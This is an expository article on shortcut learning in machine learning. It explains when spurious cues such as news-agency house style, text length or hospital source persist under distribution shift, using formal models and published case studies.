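# Do learned shortcuts persist in new data? Measuring a model's reliance on spurious cues under distribution shift

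## What it means for a learned shortcut to persist

In machine learning, a shortcut, or spurious cue, is a feature that predicts the label (the right answer for an item) in a model's training data but is not part of the task. Its link to the label can therefore change in new data. A model that relies on the shortcut may then fail, though it may still score well on new data where the link happens to hold.

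One of the most widely used datasets for training fake-news classifiers contains 21,417 articles labelled real, all from the news agency Reuters, and 23,481 labelled fake, from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. The Reuters articles share a house style that includes datelines, weekday names and "said" after each quotation, while the fake ones have features common in web publishing, such as image credits and invitations to watch a video. Verma (2026) audited the dataset in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* and found the agency's name in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A model can therefore separate the two groups by recognising Reuters articles, without learning to judge whether an article is true.

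Developers usually divide such a collection at random into three splits. They train the model on the training split, use the validation split to choose between versions of the model, and compute the score on the test split, which they hold back until the end. The collection behind all three splits is the source corpus. A shifted corpus is new data with a different distribution from the source corpus, such as articles on other topics or from publishers absent from the training data. It can also come from the same publisher as the source corpus. Researchers call data in-distribution if it follows the training distribution and out-of-distribution if it does not.

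In this example, the shortcut is house style. A core feature is one that belongs to the task itself and should predict the label wherever the task is the same. Here, it is whatever in the text bears on the truth of its claims. This feature is hard to detect because, as Verma points out, judging a claim generally takes evidence from outside the text, whereas house style appears in every paragraph.

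### A definition, and the disagreement over it

The term "shortcut learning" goes back to *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), by Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), which treats a causal variant of the problem, credits them with coining it. They applied it to failures that already had several names, including "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect", named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's posture. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Other writers use the word for the feature behind the rule. The second usage is more convenient for measurement because it lets us ask separately whether a given model follows the feature.

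Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, give a compact formal version. They split the model's input into a core part and a spurious part, write $y$ for the label, and require two things:

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment}.$$

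The symbol $\perp$ stands for statistical independence, and the bar means "given". So in training the spurious feature gives information about the label beyond what the core feature gives, and in deployment it adds none. For example, if the claims in two articles look equally plausible, the article in agency style is still much more likely to be labeled "real" in the Reuters collection. Style would add no information among publishers who print true and false stories in the same style.

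This definition is awkward for studying persistence for two reasons. First, if the core feature determined the label completely, no other feature could add information, so nothing else would count as a shortcut, even if a model had put weight on it. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) analyses such a case, in which the core cue is always right and training still gives the shortcut some weight. Second, a cue that still adds information in the new data does not count as spurious there, so the definition settles in advance what the study is meant to find out. *Not Eliminate but Aggregate* (Honda, Oka et al., 2024) requires only that the cue's association with the label changes under relevant shifts. For a study that has not yet examined the new data, it is enough that the association *can* change.

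Researchers have no agreed definition of a spurious correlation. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers to see why researchers call a correlation spurious. The most common reason was failure to generalise (44%), followed by irrelevance to the task (36%). Only 4% appealed to causation, although "spurious" means "non-causal" in statistics. Bell and Wang also found that researchers rarely specify which new data a correlation must hold on. No correlation holds under every conceivable distribution, so anyone who calls a feature spurious for failing to generalise has to name the shifted corpus.

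Defining spurious features by their relevance to the task avoids part of this trouble. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of sorting photographs into waterbirds and landbirds. The lake behind a bird is spurious if the task is to judge by the bird, but it is relevant if the task is to judge by habitat, in which case the plumage is spurious. On this view, the strength of a correlation has no bearing on whether it is spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label, and *Navigating Shortcuts* objects to that kind of definition because even a perfect correlation can be spurious. The Reuters collection supports this objection, since the agency's name predicts the label almost perfectly but is irrelevant to truth.

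A different school defines the shortcut by what the model does. It looks at conflict items, on which the shortcut points to a wrong label, as opposed to aligned items, on which it points to the right one. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, work with pairs of inputs. For a feature $\alpha$ and a rival feature $\beta$, they collect the pairs that differ in $\alpha$ and match in $\beta$, and compute

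$$S_\alpha = P(\text{model gives both the same answer}) - P(\text{both have the same label}).$$

$S_\beta$ is the same quantity for pairs that differ in $\beta$ and match in $\alpha$. Feature $\alpha$ is a shortcut relative to $\beta$ if $S_\alpha < S_\beta$, and the shortcut bias is $(S_\beta - S_\alpha)/2$. For example, if $\alpha$ is house style and $\beta$ is truthfulness, a model that answers based only on style gives different answers to two true articles in different styles, so $S_\alpha = 0 - 1 = -1$. It gives the same answer to a true and a false article in the same style, so $S_\beta = 1 - 0 = 1$, and the bias is 1, the maximum. A model that answers based only on truth has $S_\alpha = S_\beta = 0$.

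This works better as a measure than as a definition, because it makes whether a feature is a shortcut depend partly on the model. House style would stop being a shortcut once someone built a classifier that ignored it, even though the articles hadn't changed.

### Three questions in one word

Someone who reports that a shortcut "persists" may mean that the cue still predicts the label in the new data, that the model still follows the cue, or that following it causes errors. Li's two-cue model shows that the correlation in training, the learned use of the shortcut and failure at test time "need not coincide", and the same caution applies to any new corpus.

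Testing whether the cue still predicts the label requires only the data, while testing whether the model still follows the cue also requires the model's answers on those data. Whether errors result depends on both, and on how well the model would have done using the core feature instead. Combining the yes-or-no answers to the first two questions gives four cases.

| | The model still follows the cue | The model does not follow the cue |
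|---|---|---|
| **The cue still predicts the label** | Accuracy stays high, and the score conceals the reliance. | The model passes up a cue that would have helped; its accuracy rests on other features. |
| **The cue no longer predicts the label** | The model makes errors wherever the cue points the wrong way. | The shortcut has dropped out; any errors have another cause. |

The top left case is the dangerous one because accuracy stays high. Verma split the news collection by date, training on earlier articles and testing on later ones, which is a common recommendation for making a test realistic. The models' accuracy barely fell. But the publishers' house styles were stable over the period, so a model that relied on this cue still got the right answer. A reader who saw only the accuracy on "future" articles would conclude that the classifier had learned something lasting about fake news,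 when the lasting pattern was house style, such as the way Reuters writes. The accuracy holds as long as the cue predicts the label, but it doesn't show how long that will be.

When people speak of shortcut failure, they usually mean that a model keeps using a cue after it has stopped predicting the label. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, trained a language model on a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles averaged 117 words and real ones 35. In a second collection, both classes ran to about 160 or 170 words, so length no longer distinguished them, and the model labelled 99.7% of the articles fake. A "long means fake" rule would produce this result, but so would anything else that made the whole second collection resemble the first one's fakes. Haroon's own check gives the length explanation only weak support. Cutting all articles in the first collection to at most 50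 words barely lowered the model's score there, so it could also use other features.

When a cue no longer predicts the label, it may have become uninformative, so a model that follows it does about as well as guessing. If the cue's link to the label has reversed, the model does worse than guessing.

A model in the top right case is less accurate on in-distribution data because it does not rely on the shortcut. Honda and colleagues note that training methods which remove reliance on shortcuts tend to have this effect, since the shortcut is a valid predictor there. Evaluating such a model on the source corpus alone would therefore penalize it for what may be its main strength.

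The third question has to be answered separately from the other two, because a model can follow a cue to different degrees. It can give the cue some weight while the core feature still determines every prediction, so that reversing the cue makes the model less confident but not wrong. An error also does not by itself show that the model followed the cue. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a study of robot control systems that take spoken or written instructions, handles this well. It tests the robot on scenes where a visual cue is associated with one task and the instruction names another, and it counts how often the robot carries out the instruction separately from how often it attempts the task the cue suggests, so a failure in which the robot does neither is not counted as taking the shortcut.

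### A frozen model and changing data

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer. Once developers freeze them, the decision rule stays as it is. A frozen news classifier cannot unlearn house style between one month and the next. If its dependence on the cue seems to have faded, the usual explanation is that the articles have changed. (A system that its developers retrain along the way is another matter: there the rule itself may have moved.)

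Tanaka and colleagues ran an experiment that isolates the effect. Their models predict which of two search algorithms will do better on an optimisation problem, using summary statistics of the values that the problem's objective function takes. The two algorithms use only the order of those values, so the researchers stretched and squeezed the values of the test problems while preserving their order. This changed many of the statistics but not the algorithms' performance, so the correct predictions stayed the same. The share of variance that one model explained ($R^2$) fell from 0.85 to 0.23, while a model restricted to statistics that the stretching doesn't affect scored 0.45 both times. The first model's weights hadn't changed either, so it fell below the restricted model only because of changes in a cue that it should not have used.

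The learned rule is fixed, but the measured dependence on a cue also depends on the data, and it can differ between corpora in at least three ways. The cue may be absent. A one-sentence political claim has no dateline or image credit, so a classifier that has learned to look for them must base its answer on other features. The cue may be weaker, as when an editor has rewritten agency copy and removed half the telltale phrasing. The cue may also take another form. If a second news agency writes in much the same register as Reuters, a model that learned the register will respond to its articles, but a model that learned the name "Reuters" will not. In each case, agreement between the cue and the model's predictions can drop even though the model's rule has not improved.

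A model can also appear to follow a shortcut when it doesn't. Nearly every article in Haroon's second collection was long by the standards of the first, so a model that always predicted "fake" for some unrelated reason would agree with a "long means fake" rule on almost every article. When a cue hardly varies in the data, high agreement is weak evidence that the model follows it.

### Why a random test split cannot reveal a shortcut

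A random split puts the same mixture of articles into the training and test sets, so house style correlates with the label equally strongly in both, apart from sampling noise. Relying on this shortcut therefore improves accuracy on the test set, as it did in training.

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. All three also work on a test set drawn at random from the same pictures, so the test score doesn't show which one the network has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, performance fell to random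 guessing because the network had learned position.

The ambiguity is harder to resolve in the news collection because it contains no pairs of articles from the same publisher in which one is true and the other false. Verma argues that a rule based on style and a rule based on truth therefore make the same errors on the training data, so no training objective computed on those data can select the right one. Collecting more articles from the same publishers would not help, nor would a bigger model, a more careful validation split or repeated cross-validation, because all of these draw on the same pool. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* cites work by D'Amour and colleagues showing that this kind of underspecification, in which models match in training but diverge in deployment, is common across machine learning.

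A classifier can score well overall while relying entirely on a shortcut, as a calculation from Verma's figures shows. If the cue is the agency's name, roughly 170 real articles lack it and about nine fake ones have it, so about 180 of the nearly 45,000 articles are conflict items. A classifier that checked only for the name would get all of them wrong and still score 99.6%. Scoring the conflict items in the test split separately would reveal the problem, but that requires a suspected cue and enough conflict items to measure. For a diffuse cue like house style, the collection has almost none.

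Some published test sets are not random draws from the training pool, and these can expose a shortcut by accident. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) describes a collection of children's chest X-rays for diagnosing pneumonia, which comes with an official test split. The study trained a classifier only on file properties, such as dimensions, size and compression settings, without showing it the images. Within the training pool, this classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) of 0.992. On the official test split it scored 0.496, which is chance level. If someone had pooled the two parts and split them again at random, as researchers sometimes do, training and test images could have shared the same file properties, and the drop in accuracy could have disappeared. The result shows that the cue does not predict the diagnosis in the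 official test split. It does not show whether a model that reads the X-rays themselves has picked up traces of the same file properties, because this classifier never saw the images.

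## When following a shortcut causes errors: a model with two cues

Li's two-cue model is simple enough that we can work out exactly when following a shortcut causes errors. Each item has a label $Y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and two cues, which are also $+1$ or $-1$. The core cue $Z$ matches the label with probability $(1+\gamma)/2$, and the shortcut $S$ matches it with probability $(1+\rho)/2$. For a news classifier, $Y$ would be "real" or "fake", $Z$ a verdict based on the article's claims, and $S$ a verdict based on house style.

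The shortcut's correlation with the label is $\rho$, and the other cue's is $\gamma$. A cue is always right if its correlation is 1, no better than a coin toss if it is 0, and always wrong if it is −1. Li divides the data into families, which could be sets of publishers or periods of time. $\rho$ differs between families, while $\gamma$ is the same in all of them. Li also assumes that the two cues err independently.

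A classifier that always answers with $Z$ (the core rule) is wrong exactly when $Z$ is wrong, and one that always answers with $S$ (the shortcut rule) is wrong exactly when $S$ is:

$$\text{error of the core rule} = 1 - \frac{1+\gamma}{2} = \frac{1-\gamma}{2}, \qquad \text{error of the shortcut rule} = 1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}.$$

The share of items that the shortcut rule gets right in a given body of data is the shortcut accuracy, $q = (1+\rho)/2$.

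### When training prefers the shortcut

Li's classifier computes a score, $w_Z Z + w_S S$, and answers with its sign. If both weights are positive, the classifier gives the cues' shared answer when they agree and follows the cue with the larger weight when they disagree. It then behaves like either the core rule or the shortcut rule, depending on which weight is larger after training.

Only the items on which the cues disagree can settle this. The shortcut is right and the core cue wrong on a share $(1-\gamma)(1+\rho)/4$ of the training items, and the reverse holds on a share $(1+\gamma)(1-\rho)/4$. The difference is $(\rho-\gamma)/2$. The shortcut rule therefore makes fewer training errors than the core rule exactly when

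$$\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma,$$

where $\rho_{\text{train}}$ is the average over the training families, weighted by how much data each contributes.

Developers usually train a classifier by minimising a smooth loss rather than an error count, which changes in jumps. Li proves that the same threshold applies to logistic regression with a ridge penalty, a standard method whose loss grows when the classifier is confidently wrong and when its weights are large. The proof replaces the two weights with their sum, $u = w_Z + w_S$, which sets the score when the cues agree, and their difference, $v = w_Z - w_S$, which sets it when they disagree. The loss then splits into a function of $u$ plus a function of $v$, each with a single minimum. At $v = 0$ the slope is $(\rho_{\text{train}}-\gamma)/4$. If $\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma$, this slope is positive, so the minimum lies at a negative $v$, where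 the shortcut has the larger weight. At $u = 0$ the slope is $-(\gamma+\rho_{\text{train}})/4$, so the best $u$ is positive. With $u$ positive and $v$ negative, the trained classifier gives the shortcut's answer for every combination of cue values.

Even a small difference in training accuracy determines which cue the model follows. If the shortcut is right on 78% of the training items and the core cue on 77.5%, the model follows the shortcut for every answer. In the Reuters collection, the agency's name alone is enough to classify about 99.6% of the articles correctly, so a core cue would have to be right more often than that for the model to follow it instead.

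With a small sample, a learner can choose the other rule by chance. Li considers a learner that picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on $n$ training items, and shows that it picks the shortcut with probability at least $1 - e^{-n(\rho_{\text{train}}-\gamma)^2/8}$. If the gap between the correlations is 0.25, 600 items are enough to make this probability greater than 99%.

### When the shortcut rule does worse than the core rule

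Once training has selected the shortcut rule, the rule's error in new data depends on $\rho_{\text{test}}$, the shortcut's correlation with the label in that data. This error exceeds the core rule's by $(\gamma-\rho_{\text{test}})/2$.

Following the shortcut therefore causes more errors than following the core rule only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < \gamma$. The training data don't determine whether this condition holds. If $\rho_{\text{test}}$ is below zero, the classifier also does worse than guessing.

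In Li's example, $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$, so training selects the shortcut rule. Li then tests this rule on one family with $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$ and another with $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.30$. The table adds an intermediate family, calculated from the same formulas.

| Data | Shortcut accuracy ($q$) | Error of the shortcut rule | Error of the core rule | Agreement between classifier and shortcut |
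|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, $\rho = 0.80$ | 90% | 10% | 22.5% | 100% |
| New data, $\rho = 0.70$ | 85% | 15% | 22.5% | 100% |
| New data, $\rho = 0.30$ | 65% | 35% | 22.5% | 100% |
| New data, $\rho = -0.30$ | 35% | 65% | 22.5% | 100% |

The classifier is the same in every row and always gives the shortcut's answer. Measuring only its agreement with the shortcut would therefore not distinguish the family where the shortcut helps from the family where it causes errors on nearly two-thirds of items.

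To find out whether following the cue was a mistake, a researcher has to compare the classifier with one that does not use the cue, because accuracy can fall even when the cue still helps. At $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, the cue has weakened and the classifier's accuracy drops from 90% to 85%, but the core rule would have scored only 77.5%.

In Li's example, the shortcut rule is more accurate than the core rule both in training and at $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, so the classifier that does better in-distribution also does better out-of-distribution. At $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.30$ the ranking reverses. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) audited leading out-of-distribution datasets in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* and found that on most of them, higher in-distribution accuracy still goes with higher out-of-distribution accuracy. They conclude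 that most of these datasets probably lack a shift that would make a shortcut harmful, so a good score on them is weak evidence about whether a model relies on one.

An average over mixed data can also hide the harm. Suppose 90% of a new corpus comes from the family with $\rho = 0.70$ and 10% from the family with $\rho = -0.30$. The shortcut rule errs on 20% of the whole corpus, which is still better than the core rule, but it errs on 65% of the smaller family. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched real benchmarks for subsets where higher in-distribution accuracy predicts lower accuracy on the new data. The subsets they found sometimes covered more than half of the shifted data.

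### A perfect core cue: weight on the shortcut, but no errors

When the core cue is always right ($Z = Y$), training still gives the shortcut some weight, but Li proves that this weight has a limit. If $\rho_{\text{train}}$ lies between 0 and 1, ridge-penalised logistic regression always ends with

$$0 < w_S < w_Z.$$

Giving the shortcut some weight makes the classifier more confident on aligned items and less confident on conflict items. Aligned items are the majority in training, so the loss falls at first. It stops falling before the shortcut outweighs the core cue, because the core cue is also right on conflict items, and the loss on those items is always lower when $w_Z$ is larger than $w_S$.

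With $\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.80$ and a penalty strength of 0.1, for example, Li's equations give weights of about 1.36 for the core cue and 0.69 for the shortcut. The classifier then puts the probability of the right label at about 89% on aligned items and 66% on conflict items. Both are above 50%, so the shortcut lowers the classifier's confidence on conflict items but causes no errors in any family, even one where it always points to the wrong label.

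Li's results therefore distinguish attraction to a cue, a switch to it, and failure, and each needs its own evidence. A researcher can detect attraction in the model's weights, or by changing only the cue and checking whether the model's confidence changes. A switch shows up in the model's answers on items where the cues disagree. Showing failure requires correct labels for the new data and an estimate of how well the core rule would do on that data. If a classifier's confidence depends on house style, that shows attraction, but it doesn't show that the classifier mislabels any article.

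A predictor can be drawn to the shortcut without switching its answers to it, even when the core cue is imperfect. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, studied almost the same two-cue setting with predictors that could be any function of the cues. In one case, the core cue is right 90% of the time, and the shortcut is right 80% and 75% of the time in two training environments. The trained predictor gives the same answers as the core rule. When the shortcut's accuracy falls to 10%, its answers stay the same, but its squared loss, which also penalises misplaced confidence, rises from about 0.15 to 0.28. The loss of a predictor that uses only the core cue stays at 0.18.

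### Which results hold in richer data

Li's proofs cover two binary cues with independent errors and a linear score, and the only experiments are simulations of the same model. Some of the results hold under weaker assumptions. For instance, the training threshold does not require independent errors, because the slope at $v = 0$ depends only on how many more items the shortcut gets right than the core cue does.

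The linear score is only a minor restriction as long as the cues' errors are independent, because the best possible predictor then also adds up weighted evidence from the two cues. Consistent with this, Kamath and colleagues found that unrestricted predictors also switch between cues. When the core cue was right 75% of the time and the shortcut was right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, the trained predictor followed the shortcut. It was then wrong on 90% of items when the shortcut's accuracy fell to 10%.

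The same proportions produce a similar result in a neural network that has to read the cues from images. In *Colored MNIST*, a task from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), the network must classify handwritten digits by whether they are below five, with a quarter of the labels deliberately flipped. Colour matches the label on 80% and 90% of images in the two training environments and on 10% in the test environment. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% on the test. Following colour alone would have given 85% and 10%, so the network relied mainly, but not exclusively, on colour. A network given greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test, a practical estimate of the accuracy the core rule could achieve.

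Even with a perfect core cue, a model can make errors by following a shortcut when the data contain many other inputs. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear logistic classifier on 1,000 items with a perfect core cue, a shortcut that was right about 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of pure noise. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the core cue's. Here $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho_{\text{train}} = 0.8$, so by Li's threshold the classifier should have learned the core rule. It got every training item right but scored below 40% on test data where the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for the aligned training items and memorised the conflict items from their noise, which did not help it classify new conflict items.

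Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) show in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that in the simpler setting, with a perfect core cue and only four combinations of cue values, the linear classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin gives the shortcut no weight. Training approaches this classifier so slowly that some shortcut weight remains in practice. But when they added a binary shortcut to handwritten digits, even the widest-margin classifier relied on it, and test accuracy on reversed data fell as the training correlation rose. Separating many varied images by their core features takes larger weights than separating a few, so a classifier can keep its weights small by using the shortcut for the many aligned images and the core features for the few conflict images.

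So $\rho_{\text{train}} > \gamma$ reliably predicts which cue the model relies on more only in settings close to Li's, where the strength of the ridge penalty doesn't affect the outcome. By contrast, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) prove in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* that with many inputs, how much of a spurious correlation the model learns depends on the penalty and on how the inputs vary together. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) reports that how easily a model can extract each cue also matters. No one has proved a comparable threshold for the large networks that classify text.

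Binary cues also rule out a failure that can occur with a cue like text length, which takes many values. With a core weight of 1.36 and a shortcut weight of 0.69, a shortcut value of −1 can't overturn a core value of +1, but a value of −3 would. A model that gives such a shortcut less weight than the core cue can therefore start making errors when new data contain more extreme values than the training data did.

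The test-side result is much more general, because it follows from counting errors. Any model that gives the shortcut's answer on every item has an error of $1-q$, whatever its architecture and however it came to follow the cue. If the shortcut always contradicts the label, such a model's accuracy should be close to zero, and *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) treats near-zero accuracy on such data as the sign that a small one-layer network relies fully on a shortcut. A model that follows the cue on only some items needs a finer measurement, because its error also depends on its answers to the other items.

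Outside Li's model, the core cue's accuracy can change as well. A classifier that judges claims, for example, may do worse on unfamiliar topics. If the core rule's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 60% in the new data, a shortcut that was right 65% of the time there would still be more accurate, even though its $\rho$ of 0.30 is well below the original $\gamma$ of 0.55. The comparison has to use the core rule's accuracy in the new data, because its accuracy in the source corpus can lead to the wrong conclusion.

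## Building predictors that see only the shortcut

To tell whether a model follows a cue, a researcher needs to know which answer the cue points to on each item. A shortcut predictor is a simple model or rule that predicts the label from the suspected shortcut alone, so its predictions provide those answers. Its accuracy gives $q$. The items it labels correctly are the aligned items, and the rest are the conflict items.

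The search for candidates can start with how people made the dataset. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, studied SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, makes another, the hypothesis, true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. For every word, the researchers computed its pointwise mutual information with each label,

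$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})},$$

which is high if the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Outdoors" and "animal" came out near the top for entailment. Both appear in the sample answer in the workers' instructions, where "There are animals outdoors" follows from a premise about two dogs in a field.

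### From a single cue to part of the input

The simplest predictor is a rule that uses one cue. Das, Zhang and Tramèr built one in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) for a dataset that tests whether a method can recognise texts from a language model's training data. The texts labelled as training data are Wikipedia pages from before 2017, and the others date from 2023 or later. The rule extracts the dates in a text and classifies the text as training data if the latest date is before 2023. It found 52.3% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. The best published method, which examines the language model itself, found 43.2% at the same false positive rate.

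A length-only model takes only the number of words as input. In SNLI, about half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. A model that answers "neutral" for the long hypotheses and "entailment" for the short ones would therefore be right about half the time on those items, compared with a third for guessing.

A metadata-only model receives facts about an item but not its content. One example is the classifier described earlier, which diagnosed pneumonia from the dimensions and compression settings of X-ray files. For news, such a model could receive an article's date and section but none of its text.

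A partial-input model is given real content, but too little to do the task. Judging whether a hypothesis follows from a premise requires reading both, yet a hypothesis-only classifier by Gururangan and colleagues labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test items correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset that crowd workers wrote in a similar way, it scored about 53%, against 35% for the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested hypothesis-only models on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six. On one of these, their model scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result from a model given both sentences (80.6%). They note that some of this success could come from knowledge of the world, since a hypothesis that is plainly true is likely to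 be entailed whatever the premise.

A bag-of-words model counts the words in a text and ignores their order, so it can combine thousands of cues. On the Wikipedia dataset, such a model raised the share of training texts found from 52.3% to 94.7%. *SoK* (2024) independently used bag-of-words classifiers to find similar differences in six such datasets. A model with this many inputs can memorise individual texts, so it needs testing on texts it was not trained on, preferably by different authors. When Das and colleagues applied one to book excerpts, it scored 91.4% on a measure where chance is 50%, but only 80.3% when no author appeared in both training and test data.

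### Guessing the label from the source

If sources differ in how often each label occurs, a predictor can identify an item's source and guess that source's usual label. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The images labeled as pneumonia made up 34.2% of those from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers also built a predictor that ignored the image and used the pneumonia rate at each patient's hospital as its prediction.

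They scored both by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia ranks above a random image without it, where ties count as half and 0.5 is chance. Ranking images by hospital rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861, and the network reached 0.931. Within a single hospital, where the rate is the same for every image and can't help rank them, the network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. On images from a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. A separate network identified the hospital from the image alone for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images, so the pneumonia network could have used the same information.

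To test whether networks used the hospital as a cue, Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients with the same overall pneumonia rate but different splits of the cases between the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal rates, a network scored 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 on the Indiana images. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 on the Indiana images. The Indiana figures are imprecise because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases, but the rise on the pooled images is strong evidence that the network had learned to use the hospital. Some of the same researchers later reported a similar problem with hip fractures in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019).

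### Searching for shortcuts automatically

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, use the trained model to find suspected shortcuts rather than relying on a researcher's suspicions. They run the model on two corpora for the same task and score each word's importance in each corpus by the model's attention weights, which control how much each word contributes to its internal summary of the text. They then subtract one score from the other. "Spielberg" becomes a suspected shortcut because it may matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews, while "great" drops out because it matters in both.

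This comparison also flags words that do express sentiment but suit only one subject, such as "delicious". To filter these out, the researchers replaced each flagged word with synonyms and kept it on the list only if the model's accuracy changed noticeably. They then asked people whether each word really determined the sentiment. For film reviews, these judges considered 2% of the top 50 words to be shortcuts when the words were ranked by importance alone, 4% after the comparison and 32% after the synonym test. For reviews of kitchen products, where many of the flagged words were brand names, the figures were 78%, 100% and 100%.

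The filter misses shortcuts that both datasets share, because the subtraction cancels them out. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that shared shortcuts are common when datasets use the same annotation protocol. For example, negation is a sign of contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so a filter that compares the two could treat "no" as a genuine cue. It would also miss the agency's name in two fake-news collections that both took their real articles from Reuters. The filter is therefore a poor starting point for a study of persistence, because it discards the shortcuts that still predict the label in the second corpus.

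Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning*, object that words providing genuine evidence can also act as shortcuts. "Good" is evidence of a positive review, but a model that relies on it alone misreads "not good". Their method masks the words of a text one by one, least important first, until the model's answer changes. It records the words left just before the change, then checks how often the model gives the same answer when those words appear in a second corpus. In a harder dataset, a model trained on MultiNLI answered "contradiction" for 80.3% of the items with "never" in the hypothesis. The method can detect a cue shared by both corpora, but it counts the cue as a shortcut only if the model does worse than usual on the new items containing it, so it excludes shortcuts that still give the right answers there.

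UNMASK does not need a second corpus. A language model reads batches of training items without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the hypothesis contains a negation word", each with a line of code that checks whether an item matches. On MultiNLI, the language model proposed 625 patterns, and removing duplicates and faulty code left 172. The program then looked for patterns associated with a label in one part of the data, checked that the association recurred in another part, and kept the ten highest-scoring ones.

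The next step tests whether a trained model follows each pattern. Suppose a pattern $b$ is associated with the label $y_k$. The informative items are those that have the pattern but a different correct label, such as hypotheses that contain "not" but don't contradict the premise. These are conflict items for the pattern. On them, UNMASK computes how often the model's answer $\hat{y}$ is the associated label,

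$$r_{\text{present}} = P(\hat{y} = y_k \mid b = 1,\; y \neq y_k),$$

and compares this with $r_{\text{absent}}$, the rate at which the model predicts $y_k$ when the pattern is absent. A pattern passes if $r_{\text{present}}$ is significantly higher. All ten passed for both of the models tested, BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that the researchers had trained on MultiNLI.

Items with the pattern may also differ from other items in ways that affect the model's answer. UNMASK therefore has a language model rewrite items to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label, and a second language model checks the result. The pattern counts as exploited if removing it lowers the tested model's probability for $y_k$ by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant. Nine of the ten patterns met this standard for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Removing word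 overlap between premise and hypothesis had the largest effects, lowering the probability of "entailment" by 11 to 15 points.

The pattern with the strongest statistical association, a word like "always" in the premise and one like "never" in the hypothesis, failed for both models. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a model exploits it. This conclusion is true in general, but the pattern is weak evidence for it. The reported drop was 7.4 points, well above the threshold, so the pattern probably failed because the drop was not statistically significant. It occurs in only 1% of contradictions. The three patterns that only BERT exploited are better evidence, because their measured effects on RoBERTa were below three points.

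A rewrite can also change more than the pattern. When an item contains several patterns, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper bound on each pattern's contribution. In a check of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 kept the correct label.

### Frozen and refitted predictors

A predictor that works on the source corpus can be applied to new data either frozen or refitted. A frozen predictor keeps the rule it learned from the source corpus, so its accuracy shows whether the cue still relates to the label in the same way. A refitted predictor uses the same cue but relearns its relationship to the label from part of the new data, and its accuracy on the rest shows whether the cue carries any information there.

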